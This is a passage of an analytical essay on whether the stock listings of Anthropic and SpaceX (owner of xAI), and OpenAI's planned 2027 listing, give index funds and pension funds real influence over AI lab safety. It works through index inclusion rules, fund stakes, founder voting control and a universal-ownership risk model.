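# Whether stock market listings of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI bring effective stewardship by universal owners

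## The hope placed in public listing and the steps it depends on

Universal owners are investors, such as large pension funds, that invest in so many companies that their returns depend more on the whole economy than on any one firm. Frontier AI labs are companies that develop the most capable general AI models. Until 2026, three of the leading labs, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were private, so the public could not buy their shares on an exchange. Their owners included founders, employees, venture capital funds, large technology companies, sovereign wealth funds and, in OpenAI's case, a nonprofit foundation. Anthropic now trades on a stock exchange, and so does SpaceX, which owns xAI.

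Some people hope that the new owners will make the labs more careful. A pension fund with money in every large company gains little if an AI lab makes large profits while damaging the fund's other investments, so it has a reason to press the lab to take fewer risks. But the fund also needs the means to do so, and many things have to go right before a saver's money gives the fund influence over a decision inside a lab.

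### How savings become shares and votes

A share is a slice of ownership in a company. Its holder has a claim on part of any profit the company pays out, can sell the share, and can usually vote at the company's annual meeting. Shareholders elect the board of directors, which hires and fires the chief executive, and vote on proposals from the board or other shareholders. Shares commonly carry one vote each, but a company can also issue shares with ten votes, or none. A private company becomes public by listing its shares, which means they are admitted to trading on an exchange. This usually happens in an initial public offering (IPO), when the company sells shares to the general public for the first time.

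Most people who own shares this way never pick them. For example, a nurse may pay into a workplace pension fund. Investors call the fund an asset owner, meaning the institution that the invested money belongs to. It will often hand the money to a fund manager, a firm that invests other people's money for a fee, and the manager may put it into an index fund. An index is a published list of shares, such as the S&P 500 for large American companies. An index fund holds those shares in the same proportions as the index, whatever its manager thinks of them. When an AI lab joins the index, the fund buys its shares, and the nurse's pension then includes a small stake in the lab, very likely without her knowing.

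When a pension saver's money reaches the lab through an index fund, her opinion doesn't go with it. The index fund holds the shares, so its manager usually casts the votes, and the pension fund often leaves the voting to the manager. The manager also votes for people who buy an index fund directly through a broker. The largest index fund managers are BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, known as the Big Three. The industry uses the term stewardship when these or other investors try to influence how companies behave through votes, meetings with companies and public statements.

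### Where the three labs stand

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, merged with xAI in early 2026, and the lab took the name SpaceXAI in July, according to Moon's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). Investors who want a stake in xAI therefore have to invest in the rocket business too. *SpaceX IPO makes history as largest ever* (Ruwitch, 2026) reported that SpaceX's shares gained 19% on their first day.

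Its record as the largest IPO lasted five months. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each and was briefly worth more than $2 trillion on the first day of trading, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. On those figures, the offering covered about a twentieth of the company, so the earlier owners still hold most of the rest. Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic also set aside up to 20% of the offering for individuals buying on their own account. Those buyers hold their shares without a fund manager.

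OpenAI has taken only a preliminary step. It announced a confidential filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Such a filing lets the regulator review a draft before the public sees it and does not commit the company to a date. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" and pushed the listing to 2027, according to Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026), citing the Financial Times, specified the first half of 2027. On December 4 the company was still private and planning to list "sometime in 2027", according to Forlini's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's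 disappointing debut* (2026).

| Lab | Status on December 4, 2026 | Key date | Raised in IPO | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | Listed | First trades June 12, 2026 | About $75 billion | Ruwitch |
| Anthropic | Listed on Nasdaq | First trades November 19, 2026 | $81.3 billion | CBS News |
| OpenAI | Private, listing planned for 2027 | Confidential filing announced June 8, 2026 | None yet | AsiaOne; Forlini |

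Anyone can already look up who may vote on what at SpaceX and Anthropic, but any claim about OpenAI's public shareholders is a forecast.

### Bostrom's case for wide ownership

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) argued in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* for spreading the ownership of AI companies as widely as possible. He uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean roughly AI capable enough to transform the economy, the labor market and national security. One or more corporations would develop it, and people, funds and governments worldwide could buy their shares. The host government would write the safety rules but promise not to seize the companies. Bostrom also proposes stronger corporate governance than large companies normally have, and international agreements where states can reach them. In June 2025 he thought the existing situation was already fairly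 close to this, since Alphabet and Meta were publicly traded and large investors could negotiate for stakes in the private labs.

The main alternatives he has in mind are a nationalized American project, modeled on the Manhattan Project, and new international bodies. He gives three reasons to prefer his plan. Property law is old and well tested, unlike an institution invented for AGI. Powerful people and rival states that own part of a company have less reason to confiscate it or race against it. And the plan could start immediately with existing companies.

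Bostrom also argues that it would be fairer than nationalization, and compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. If a fraction *p* of the world's people share something equally and everybody else gets nothing, the coefficient is 1 − *p*. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so a project owned equally by all Americans and only by them would have a coefficient of about 0.96. Bostrom estimates the coefficient for worldwide stock ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, which is also very unequal, but less so.

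These figures describe who gets the money, but they are a poor guide to who controls the votes, because fund managers control most of the votes on shares in index funds. Bostrom acknowledges this in a footnote, citing a 2017 estimate that the Big Three control about a quarter of the votes in S&P 500 companies. He answers that democracies work in a similar way, with citizens delegating power to officials. The comparison seems loose, because people elect a politician for what she will do in office, whereas savers usually choose an index fund for its low fee.

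Bostrom makes other concessions, and calls the model "very imperfect". People in poor countries would have very little influence per person, though he thinks most of the realistic alternatives would give them less. Ownership is also only half of governance, and the other half is government rules. When several companies compete, one that holds back a harmful product may lose the sale to another. If AI advances faster than regulators can write rules, he expects the outcome to depend increasingly on the judgment of whoever holds the key positions. Shareholders who vote once a year would presumably respond even more slowly than regulators.

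Bostrom's proposal has less bearing on investor pressure than one might expect. He suggests that an AGI company would pay more attention than most to what its shareholders want apart from profit, because its products could change their lives in many other ways. But in his scheme wide ownership is mainly meant to keep the peace and share the gains, and the host government is responsible for stopping unsafe products. His illustrative company has a class of shares with 1,000 votes each, which it might allot to founders, although ideally he would like both votes and profits to be widely spread. One could accept the whole proposal and still expect pension funds to have no effect on how a lab handles risk.

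### The case from universal ownership

The stronger claim, that diversified investors will themselves push for safety, has supporters in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. Pension funds and insurers have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act in the interest of the people whose money they look after. Many read it as a duty to earn the highest return, which seems to rule out giving up profit for the sake of the world. The supporters therefore count only the harm that comes back to the investor's own portfolio. A company that endangers the economy lowers the value of the investor's other holdings, so restraining it can leave the investor better off even if the company earns less.

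In this reasoning, the investor first picks something it wants a lab to do, such as moving engineers from new products to safety research, and estimates how much profit the lab would lose by doing it. Then it estimates how much its whole portfolio would gain from the lower chance of disaster. It also has to allow for savers close to retirement bearing the cost now while younger savers get most of the benefit. If the gain is still larger than the cost, the investor should push the lab to make the change and accept a lower return on the lab's shares.

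A rough calculation shows how large that price could be. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AGI arrives in the coming decades, a 50% chance that it then pursues goals its makers did not intend, and a 50% chance that investors lose everything if it does. The expected loss is then 5% of the portfolio (20% × 50% × 50%). If AI companies make up 20% of the portfolio, the investor could give up as much as 25% of the value of those holdings (5% divided by 20%) and be no worse off.

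The inputs are at best guesses, as the people who propose them say. The last step also assumes that investor pressure removes the danger altogether, and 25% of the holdings is the most an investor should pay for that. Pressure that reduced the danger by a tenth would be worth a tenth as much, or 2.5% of the holdings. The amount worth paying therefore depends as much on whether stewardship works as on how dangerous AI is.

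Supporters also concede two other serious problems. Teaching investors how powerful AI might become could make them want it sooner. A pension fund's demand for protection against catastrophe could also be distorted before it reaches an engineering team, and lead instead to more work on a nearer, more familiar problem such as biased algorithms. These concessions leave open whether investor pressure would reduce the danger from AI at all.

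Still, unlike Bostrom's own proposal, this argument offers a reply to his worry about competitors. An investor who owns shares in all the rivals does not care which of them makes the sale, and can ask all of them to hold back. This works only if the investor owns shares in the rivals and can influence them.

### Seven premises

Put together, the hope that listing will bring effective stewardship rests on seven claims.

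1. **Index funds will buy the labs.** Listing does not by itself put a share in anyone's pension. The firms that compile the indexes have to admit the company, and the weight they give it determines how much the funds buy.
2. **The funds' diversified clients gain from less systemic risk.** Systemic risk here means a danger that one company's conduct creates for the economy as a whole and that diversification cannot remove. The clients' gain has to exceed what they lose on the labs' own shares.
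3. **Fund managers earn enough from acting on that interest to make the effort worthwhile.** The managers live on fees, and the losses and gains in the portfolio belong mostly to their clients.
4. **The managers have the staff and the legal room to do it.** Somebody has to understand the labs well enough to ask for something specific, and the law has to permit the asking.
5. **The votes of outside shareholders can decide something.** In a controlled company, where one person or group holds more than half of the votes for directors, the outsiders can vote together and still lose.
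6. **The managers will cast those votes against founders.** The opposite habit is deference, in which a manager supports a company's leaders even though its clients' interests favor opposing them.
7. **The labs change what they do as a result.** A company can lose a vote, publish a policy and carry on as before.

The argument depends on all seven claims being true, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each claim independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all seven were true would be about 21%. At 90% each, it would be about 48%. If an early claim is false, it can also make later ones irrelevant. For example, a manager's willingness to oppose a founder hardly matters if the fund owns no shares.

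The arithmetic is only a rough guide. The claims are not independent, because a manager that earns nothing from stewardship is unlikely to hire many people to do it. Most are also matters of degree. For example, an index fund can own a small share of a lab, and a stewardship team can know something about AI but not enough.

More importantly, the seven claims describe only one way that savers could influence the labs. A pension fund that keeps its own votes can use them even if its fund manager does not find stewardship profitable. But it cannot outvote a founder who holds a majority of the votes. To challenge such a founder, investors would have to turn to a court or a regulator.

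## Index inclusion: when funds buy a listed lab and how much

The first of the seven premises is that index funds will buy the labs. Anyone can check this against dates and numbers, because index providers, the firms that compile indexes, publish their rules in advance. By early December 2026, index funds had bought shares in both SpaceX and Anthropic, but only a very small part of either company.

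### How a company gets into an index

An index provider usually considers a company's market value, how long its shares have traded, whether it makes a profit and how large its free float is. Market value is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. A minimum trading period gives the market time to settle on a price before index funds have to buy the shares. The free float consists of the shares that the public can buy, not those that insiders and strategic partners hold.

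Most index providers also use the float to set a company's weight, the fraction of the index it makes up. A company worth $2 trillion with a 5% float counts as if it were worth $100 billion. In a consultation paper, S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) estimated that a company with $100 billion of float would make up 0.179% of the S&P 500, and one with $2 trillion would make up 3.454%. A saver with $1,000 in an S&P 500 fund would own $1.79 of the company in the first case and $34.54 in the second.

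### Five providers' rules

The Nasdaq-100 tracks 100 of the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange. Under a "fast entry" rule that took effect on May 1, Nasdaq (2026) ranks a new company at the end of its seventh trading day, counting all its shares, including any that do not trade. If the company would be among the 40 largest in the index, Nasdaq normally announces its addition after the tenth trading day and adds it after the fifteenth. Smaller companies still wait at least three full calendar months. Nasdaq has no profit test and no longer requires a minimum float, but it limits a company's weight to three times what its float alone would justify. A company with a 5% float therefore counts at 15% of the value of its listed shares, and one with a float of more than a third counts in full.

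The S&P 500 is much harder to enter. A company must have traded for 12 months and have a float of at least 10%. It must also have made a profit under standard American accounting rules, both in its latest quarter and over the last four quarters combined. A company can therefore pass with a loss in one of the earlier quarters, though news reports often describe the rule as four profitable quarters in a row. A committee then decides whether to add a company that qualifies.

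In April, S&P proposed halving the wait for inclusion to six months and exempting the very largest companies from the profit and float tests. In June, S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) rejected all three changes for the S&P 500, saying that size alone should not justify an exception. It relaxed the float rule only for its total market indexes, which aim to cover nearly every American share.

The other three providers admit giant companies within days. According to FTSE Russell's *Russell US Equity Indexes* (2026), a very large IPO can join the Russell 1000, an index of large American companies, after five trading days. At least 5% of the shares and 5% of the votes must be in public hands, but a company that falls short because of temporary limits on selling has 12 months to meet those thresholds.

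More than $3 trillion in Vanguard index funds track indexes from CRSP, the Center for Research in Security Prices, according to Morningstar's *The SpaceX IPO*. Since 2017, CRSP has added eligible IPOs on their fifth trading day, according to Morningstar, which owns it. It used to exclude companies with a small percentage of their shares in the float. Since April, such a company can qualify if its float meets a minimum value, about $3.3 billion on December 2025 figures, according to CRSP's *Changes to Float Shares Investability Screen* (2026).

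MSCI, whose indexes cover stock markets worldwide, did not need to change its rules. Its *Large IPOs and Index Inclusion* (2026) describes rules dating from 2007 that admit large IPOs after ten trading days. To qualify in May 2026, an American company needed a market value of about $26 billion and a float worth about $13 billion.

| Index | Earliest entry for a giant IPO | Float rule | SpaceX | Anthropic |
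|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq-100 | After 15 trading days | No minimum, but weight capped at three times float | July 7, 2026 | Due December 21, 2026 |
| Russell 1000 | After 5 trading days | 5% within 12 months | After the close on June 26, 2026 | Due in December 2026 |
| CRSP | Fifth trading day | Float worth about $3.3 billion | June 2026 | Late November 2026, if CRSP followed its usual timetable |
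| MSCI | After 10 trading days | Float worth about $13 billion | June 29, 2026 | After the close on November 30, 2026 |
| S&P 500 | After 12 months, with a profit test | At least 10% | June 2027 at the earliest | November 2027 at the earliest |

Quartz reported SpaceX's entry into the Nasdaq-100, and Stocktwits' *SpaceX Closes Up 19%* (2026) gave its Russell and MSCI inclusion dates. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) gave Anthropic's Nasdaq-100 date. *Anthropic(ANT.US)将于本月获纳入纳指100，数十亿美元被动买盘蓄势待发* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, gave Anthropic's Russell and MSCI dates.

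Anthropic would normally have joined the Nasdaq-100 after its fifteenth trading day, December 10. But its seventh trading day, November 30, was also the day Nasdaq took its measurements for the index's annual review. In that case, the rules move the company's entry to the date of the review, December 21.

The S&P 500 dates are the earliest possible, and the companies could miss them by years. Tesla had been listed for more than ten years when it met the profit requirement in 2020, as Morningstar notes. SpaceX lost $4.94 billion in 2025. Anthropic lost about $81 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic Just Went Public at $1.5 Trillion* (FitzGerald, 2026). The test covers only the last four quarters, so that loss will no longer count by November 2027, but Anthropic would still have to be profitable over the four quarters that do count. If OpenAI lists in 2027, it could not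 enter before 2028.

### Whether Nasdaq changed its rule to win SpaceX

Nasdaq runs both an exchange, which competes for listings, and an index open only to companies listed on that exchange. A company that expects index funds to buy its shares quickly has a reason to choose Nasdaq, and MarketWatch reports that some companies have moved there because they hoped to join the index. Nasdaq proposed fast entry in February 2026 and approved it on March 30. SpaceX listed on Nasdaq on June 12.

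The New York Stock Exchange, Nasdaq's main competitor, publicly questioned the change, according to LeoDex's *Nasdaq cuts Nasdaq-100 entry to 15 trading days, chasing mega-cap IPOs* (2026). *Letter Type B*, a form letter that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published, called the package "a fundamental departure from the index's role as a replicable benchmark" and argued that a short wait leaves too little time for the market to find a price.

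Nasdaq (2026) reported in its consultation summary that fund managers and other professionals mostly supported fast entry, while several individual investors opposed it in almost identical words. Nasdaq's reason for fast entry was that an index of the largest companies on the exchange should contain those companies. Its one concession was to change its original proposal, which would have weighted companies at up to five times their float.

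Nasdaq also argued that the new weighting is more cautious than the old one. Previously, a company with a 10% float entered at the full value of its listed shares, or ten times its float. That argument holds for companies with floats between 10% and a third, but not for SpaceX, because its float was about 4% and the old minimum would have excluded it.

The other providers' behavior complicates the accusation. FTSE Russell and CRSP own no American exchange and had no listing to win, yet both loosened their rules in the same spring. FTSE Russell named SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic in its consultation paper as reasons to consider a change. Morningstar's *Big IPO Energy* (2026) describes CRSP's new rule as "principles-based, not event-driven", which is hard to reconcile with the timing. Nasdaq had also shortened its waiting period in April 2012, from two years to three months, according to Invesco's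 *An evolving index for an evolving market*.

It seems clear that Nasdaq rewrote the rule with listings like SpaceX's in mind, and that it stood to gain from them. It is unproven whether SpaceX would otherwise have listed elsewhere. The dispute matters less for stewardship than it did for the share price, because the purchases that fast entry brought forward by months were small relative to the company's size.

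### How much the funds buy

The amount that index funds must buy equals the money tracking the index multiplied by the company's weight. Nasdaq's FAQ (2026) gives the example of a hypothetical company worth $1 trillion with a 6% float, or $60 billion. Nasdaq would weight it at three times its float, or $180 billion, which was about 1% of the index in March 2026. If funds with $600 billion track the index, they must buy $6 billion of shares, which is 10% of the float but only 0.6% of the company.

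By the same calculation, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, so it sold about 980 million shares. The offering valued the company at $1.5 trillion, which implies about 18 billion shares in total and a float of 5.4%. At the December 3 closing price of $121.04, the company was worth about $2.2 trillion and the float about $119 billion. Three times the float is $356 billion.

Anthropic's weight in the index can be estimated from SpaceX's. Nasdaq counted SpaceX at about $300 billion in July, and the bank J.P. Morgan put its weight at roughly 1.3%, according to Quartz. In proportion, Anthropic's weight would be about 1.5%. With $800 billion tracking the index, the funds would buy about $12 billion of Anthropic's shares, or 0.56% of the company. If the March ratio in Nasdaq's example still held, the weight would be about 2% and the funds would buy $16 billion of shares, or about 0.7%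 of the company.

MarketWatch gives Anthropic a lower market value, $1.58 trillion, at the same share price. That implies 13 billion shares, so it probably leaves some out. Using this lower value would raise the 0.56% to about 0.8%.

Published estimates of the purchases vary a lot. Faisal's *Anthropic Joins the Nasdaq-100* (2026) reported $4.6 billion from the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) cited Investing.com for its figure, and 金融界 reported that J.P. Morgan expected more than $12 billion.

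| Estimate for Anthropic | Purchases | Share of the company | Share of the float |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in Faisal | $4.6 billion | 0.2% | 4% |
| Investing.com, in Inquisitr | About $6 billion | 0.3% | 5% |
| J.P. Morgan, in 金融界 | Over $12 billion | Over 0.5% | Over 10% |
| Calculation from the December 3 price | About $12 billion | 0.6% | 10% |

Part of the gap probably comes from the share price. Anthropic's shares fell as low as $81.91 on November 24 and then rose by almost half. At the IPO price of $83, the calculation above would give about $8.5 billion instead of $12 billion.

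Most of the difference between estimates probably comes from what each analyst counts as money tracking the index. More than 200 investment products with over $800 billion track it, but CME Group (2026), which runs futures exchanges, counts $1.4 trillion by including futures, options and similar contracts. Others seem to count much less. J.P. Morgan expected $4.3 billion of purchases when SpaceX joined, which at a weight of 1.3% implies about $330 billion of tracking money. Investing.com's estimate for Anthropic attributes three quarters of the purchases to one fund, Invesco QQQ, which also suggests a narrow count.

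For stewardship, the share of the company matters more than the dollar amount, and it can be written as a simple formula. Let *f* be the float as a fraction of all shares, *A* the money tracking the index and *M* the total value that Nasdaq uses to weight the index. For a company with a float of less than a third and all its shares listed, the funds end up with this fraction of the company:

3 × *f* × *A* / *M*

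The company's share price hardly affects how many shares the funds buy, because a higher price raises both the cost of the shares and the company's weight in the index. SpaceX's weight implies that *M* was about $23 trillion, so *A* / *M* is about 3.5%. Once the float passes a third, the factor 3 × *f* drops out and the Nasdaq-100 funds hold about 3.5% of the listed shares, which is the most they could hold on today's figures.

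The other indexes add to this. SBS Star's *Early Inclusion of SpaceX in Major Indices Sparks Warning of 'Reflexive Loop'* reports that the forecasting firm Intropic expected index funds of all kinds to hold about 30% of SpaceX's float within 15 days of its listing, compared with 4% without early entry. Since the float is 4.24% of the company, a 30% share of it is about 1.3% of the company.

### What the Big Three hold in SpaceX

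Large American fund managers have to disclose their shareholdings every quarter. In November, EconoTimes' *State Street's SpaceX Position Includes 19.3 Million Class A Shares* (2026) reported that State Street, the smallest of the Big Three, held 19.3 million of the SpaceX shares that the public can buy. At the $147 that SpaceX shares reached that week, the holding was worth about $2.8 billion.

State Street held about 0.15% of SpaceX. This percentage is based on a total of about 13.1 billion shares of all classes, calculated from the $135 IPO price and market value of roughly $1.77 trillion given in World Advisors' *The SpaceX IPO and Its Implications for Index Fund Investors* (2026).

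Vanguard's funds that track CRSP indexes hold an estimated $5.2 billion of SpaceX shares, or about 0.2% of the company. SpaceX entered those indexes with a float worth $109.2 billion, 4.5% of its $2.4 trillion market value, according to Morningstar. A float of that size would have a weight of about 0.17% in S&P's comparable total market index, and the estimate applies that weight to the $3 trillion in the Vanguard funds. Vanguard may hold more in total, because it also offers actively managed funds.

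If BlackRock's stake is similar to Vanguard's, the Big Three together own about 0.6% of SpaceX. By the 2017 estimate that Bostrom cites, they control about a quarter of the votes in S&P 500 companies, roughly 40 times their share of SpaceX. Even if the estimates for Vanguard and BlackRock were too low by a factor of three, the Big Three would hold less than 2% of SpaceX.

### How the stakes could grow

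The float is small mainly because of lock-ups, agreements that stop employees and early investors from selling for a period after the IPO. SpaceX's lock-ups last between 180 and 366 days, according to FTSE Russell. 金融界 reports that Anthropic's first lock-up covers up to 303 million shares and ends on December 15, and that others end in stages over the following 12 months.

When a lock-up ends, index providers can start counting the shares as float, even if their owners don't want to sell. The company's weight then rises, and index funds have to buy more. Providers generally still exclude shares owned by founders, other insiders or strategic partners.

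Funds make the extra purchases after a delay, because Nasdaq updates floats only at its quarterly reviews and leaves out shares that are still locked up at that point. Anthropic will therefore enter the index on December 21 without the shares released six days earlier. If all 303 million counted at the March 2027 review, its float would rise from 5.4% to about 7.1%, and the Nasdaq-100 funds would need about 30% more shares. S&P may spread large float increases over several steps to avoid disrupting the market.

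Entry into the S&P 500 would lead index funds to buy more shares than the end of any single lock-up would. The Vanguard 500 Index Fund alone had $1.675 trillion in June 2026, according to FitzGerald. With today's float of $119 billion, Anthropic's weight in the index would be about 0.21%, and the fund would buy about $3.5 billion of its shares. If the float grew to $1 trillion, the weight would be about 1.76% and the fund would own $29 billion of shares, or 1.3% of Anthropic. That's more than twice what all the Nasdaq-100 funds together are likely to buy in December.

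The table applies two rules of thumb to a lab that has entered the S&P 500. The first is Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate, reported by CME Group, that S&P 500 funds would need 19% of SpaceX's float if it joined the index. The second is that the Big Three control about a quarter of the votes in a typical S&P 500 company, where most shares are in the float.

| Float, as a share of the company | S&P 500 funds (19% of float) | Big Three (25% of float) |
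|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 1% |
| 25% | 5% | 6% |
| 50% | 10% | 13% |
| 75% | 14% | 19% |

The two columns overlap because the Big Three manage many of the S&P 500 funds, so adding them would count some holdings twice. The first row is hypothetical because a company with a 5% float could not enter the index.

Index funds might plausibly own around 1% of Anthropic in early 2027, several percent once most of the lock-ups have ended, and 10% or more only after it joins the S&P 500. Joining requires a year of profits and the index committee's approval, so it may happen in late 2027 or, as with Tesla, many years later. SpaceX could join a few months sooner, but its float may stay smaller if its founder keeps his shares.

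### What diffuse ownership means here

Ownership of the labs is already becoming diffuse, measured by the number of people with a stake. Millions of people hold Nasdaq-100 funds, and anyone with $10,000 in one will own about $150 of Anthropic by Christmas. Many more own a little through funds that track the CRSP, Russell or MSCI indexes. This spreads some of the gains and losses widely, which is part of what Bostrom wanted.

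Ownership is still concentrated when measured by number of shares. At listing, about 95% of each company was outside the float. FitzGerald reports that Amazon and Google will each own more than 5% of Anthropic after converting other investments into shares. Each will therefore hold roughly as much of the company as the entire float.

S&P 500 funds own shares in Amazon and in Google's parent company, Alphabet, which both own shares in Anthropic. The funds' investors therefore had an indirect stake in Anthropic before it listed. But this doesn't give their fund managers any votes at Anthropic. Amazon and Google decide how to use whatever voting rights come with their Anthropic shares, and a fund manager who disagrees would have to raise it with those companies.

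The end of the lock-ups will make ownership more diffuse, since many employees and venture funds will want to sell. But holders who want to keep their shares still can, and the most important of these at SpaceX is Elon Musk, who has about 82% of the votes.

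## Universal ownership: whether diversified investors gain from less AI risk

The second premise is that people who invest through index funds would be better off if the labs took fewer risks. These funds own perhaps 1% of each listed lab, but a much larger share of the banks, retailers and drug companies that an AI disaster could ruin. The premise concerns only the savers' interests. Their fund managers earn fees and may see the matter differently.

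### What makes an owner universal

Hawley (2011), in *Towards a Fiduciary Capitalism Perspective on Business Ethics*, described universal owners as investors that own a representative cross section of everything they could invest in, which increasingly means companies worldwide.

Universal ownership goes further than ordinary diversification, which protects an investor from the failure of any one company. *Systematic Stewardship* (Gordon 2022) gives the example of an index fund that owns both Burger King and McDonald's. If one takes customers from the other, the fund's gain and loss roughly cancel. But no mix of shares protects the fund from a danger that hits most companies at once. Finance textbooks call this systematic risk, and the systemic risk from a careless lab would be one source of it. A universal owner therefore tries to reduce the danger itself.

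Universal ownership differs from common ownership, though the same funds are often involved. A universal owner gains by preventing damage to the whole economy, which also helps workers and customers. Common ownership means that investors own several competitors in one industry and gain when those companies stop undercutting each other, which raises prices for customers. Hart and Zingales (2022), in *The New Corporate Governance*, report an estimate that common ownership raised American air fares by 3% to 7%, and a later study that disputes it.

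An investor who asked Anthropic, SpaceX and Alphabet to slow down together might reduce the danger, but might also reduce competition and raise prices. Outsiders can find it hard to tell which of these the investor wanted. Kahan and Rock (2023), in *Systemic Stewardship with Tradeoffs*, warn that investors who press oil companies to produce less could be accused of joining "climate cartels", whatever their motive.

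Ethical investors will accept lower returns to avoid profiting from something they think is wrong, and they often sell the shares. Universal owners are trying to make money, and selling does little for them because the company would still endanger their other investments just as much under new shareholders.

### From pension funds to stewardship

According to Gordon, the term "universal owner" entered debates about corporate governance in the 1990s and at first referred to pension funds. Robert Monks and Nell Minow wrote in 1996 that a pension fund could care about pollution and vocational education, which the owner of a single company would regard as costs. Hawley and Williams reported in *The Emergence of Fiduciary Capitalism* (1997) that pension funds, mutual funds and similar institutions had come to own more than half of the shares in the 1,000 largest American corporations. In *The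 Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000), they argued that extensive diversification had made these institutions universal owners.

Condon (2021), in *Externalities and the Common Owner*, turned the idea into a test. A diversified investor should want a company to stop harming others if the investor's share of the cost of stopping is smaller than its share of the benefit. Condon applied the test to BlackRock's stakes in ExxonMobil and Chevron. If BlackRock could force both companies to cut their emissions by 40%, and their shares fell by 20% as a result, its funds would lose $6.3 billion. But a standard climate model, with future damage discounted at 7% a year, put the benefit to the rest of BlackRock's portfolio at $9.7 billion, for a net gain of $3.4 billion.

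Gordon's version requires less of investors. His main example is a bank so large that its failure would damage the whole financial system, as Lehman Brothers' did in 2008. He argues that if an activist investor wants such a bank to take bigger risks, an index fund should side with the cautious managers, even if the activist's plan would raise the bank's share price. He expects index funds mostly to react to other shareholders' proposals, and to ask companies to disclose their risks.

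For people who fear an AI catastrophe, a lab resembles Gordon's bank more than Condon's oil companies. Gordon concedes that no single company's emissions can cause a climate shock, but one lab's mistake might cause a disaster. If so, the link between one company's decision and everybody's portfolio is more direct for AI than for climate change. But investors who use the theory have mostly applied it to other risks. A guide for asset owners from the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR, 2025) gives climate change, income inequality and unequal healthcare as its examples of systemic risk.

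### How much risk each owner would accept

A simple model shows why the two kinds of owner disagree. Suppose a lab worth *L* could release an AI model before it finishes testing. Early release would add *G* to the lab's value, but it would also add a probability *p* of a disaster that destroys the lab and a fraction *d* of the value of all other companies, together worth *M*.

Someone who owns only the lab's shares weighs a gain of *G* against an expected loss of *p* × *L*. She accepts the risk as long as

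*p* < *G* / *L*

Someone who owns the same fraction of every company has the same gain to consider, but an expected loss of *p* × (*L* + *dM*). He accepts the risk only if

*p* < *G* / (*L* + *dM*)

The size of the stake cancels out, so the limit is the same for a nurse with $1,000 in the market as for a pension fund with $100 billion.

Take *L* = $1.5 trillion, the value at which Anthropic sold its shares, *G* = $150 billion, *M* = $100 trillion and *d* = 0.5. These figures are illustrative and do not estimate the danger. An investor who owns only the lab accepts any risk below 10%, while one who owns the whole market accepts only a risk below about 0.29%, or one in 340. At a risk of 1%, the release is worth $135 billion to investors who own only the lab, but it costs those who own the whole market an expected $365 billion.

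A founder with most of her wealth in the lab is in nearly the same position as the first owner. The second owner's limit is probably still too high, because the model treats a 1% chance of losing $100 as no worse than losing $1, while Gordon stresses that investors also dislike risk itself. If we make the common assumption that every halving of a person's wealth hurts equally, the limit falls from 0.29% to 0.21%.

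Real index funds also own less of the labs than of other companies. If a lab's float is 5%, a fund that weights companies by float owns a twentieth as much of the lab as of a company whose shares all trade. The fund gets a twentieth of the gain but bears nearly all the loss, so its limit falls to about 0.015%.

Diversified investors already had a reason to want careful labs when the labs were private, because they stood to lose from a disaster and owned almost nothing that would gain from the labs taking risks. Listing gives these investors votes, but each share they buy also gives them slightly more to gain from that risk-taking.

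### When other companies profit from AI

The model has so far left out the main reason that investors are excited about AI, which is that it could make many other companies more profitable. Let *B* be the amount that the risky decision adds to the value of those companies if nothing goes wrong. The diversified owner's limit becomes

(*G* + *B*) / (*L* + *dM*)

| Effect of the decision on other companies' value | Highest risk the diversified owner accepts |
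|---|---|
| Falls by $150 billion | 0% |
| No change | 0.29% |
| Rises by $1 trillion (1%) | 2.2% |
| Rises by $5 trillion (5%) | 10% |
| Rises by $10 trillion (10%) | 20% |

In the first row, the lab makes its whole gain by taking business from other companies, for example by replacing their software. An investor who owns both the lab and those companies gains nothing, so he should refuse any risk. At a rise of 5%, the diversified owner is as willing to gamble as someone who owns only the lab, and above 5% he is more willing. In general, he is more cautious than the lab's owner only if *B* / *dM* is smaller than *G* / *L*, which means that the rewards are more concentrated in the lab than the damage is.

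Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Universal Asset Owners' *What a Universal Owner Actually Owns When It Owns AI* (2026) reports that economists disagree about whether AI will lift the whole economy or mostly move profits from one company to another.

Whether holders of American index funds would gain also depends on what the index already contains. Seven large technology companies with a stake in AI make up about 35% of the S&P 500, up from about 12% a decade ago, according to Universal Asset Owners, which drafts its research with AI assistance and takes these figures from an investment website. If a strict safety measure lowered the value of those seven companies by 10%, an index fund would lose 3.5% of its value today, compared with 1.2% a decade ago. To make up for that loss, the measure would have to reduce the chance of losing half the portfolio by 7 percentage points,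 compared with 2.4 points a decade ago. Few single measures could plausibly reduce the risk by 7 points.

This is probably the most serious problem for the premise, but two things make it less serious. First, *B* includes only the extra profit from taking the risk, compared with being careful, and most of AI's benefits would still arrive after a delay. If AI added 2% a year to the value of other companies, a six-month delay everywhere would cost them about 1%, or $1 trillion in the example. The limit would then be 2.2%, well above 0.29% but far below the lab owner's 10%. A delay at one lab would cost other companies less, because they could buy AI from its competitors.

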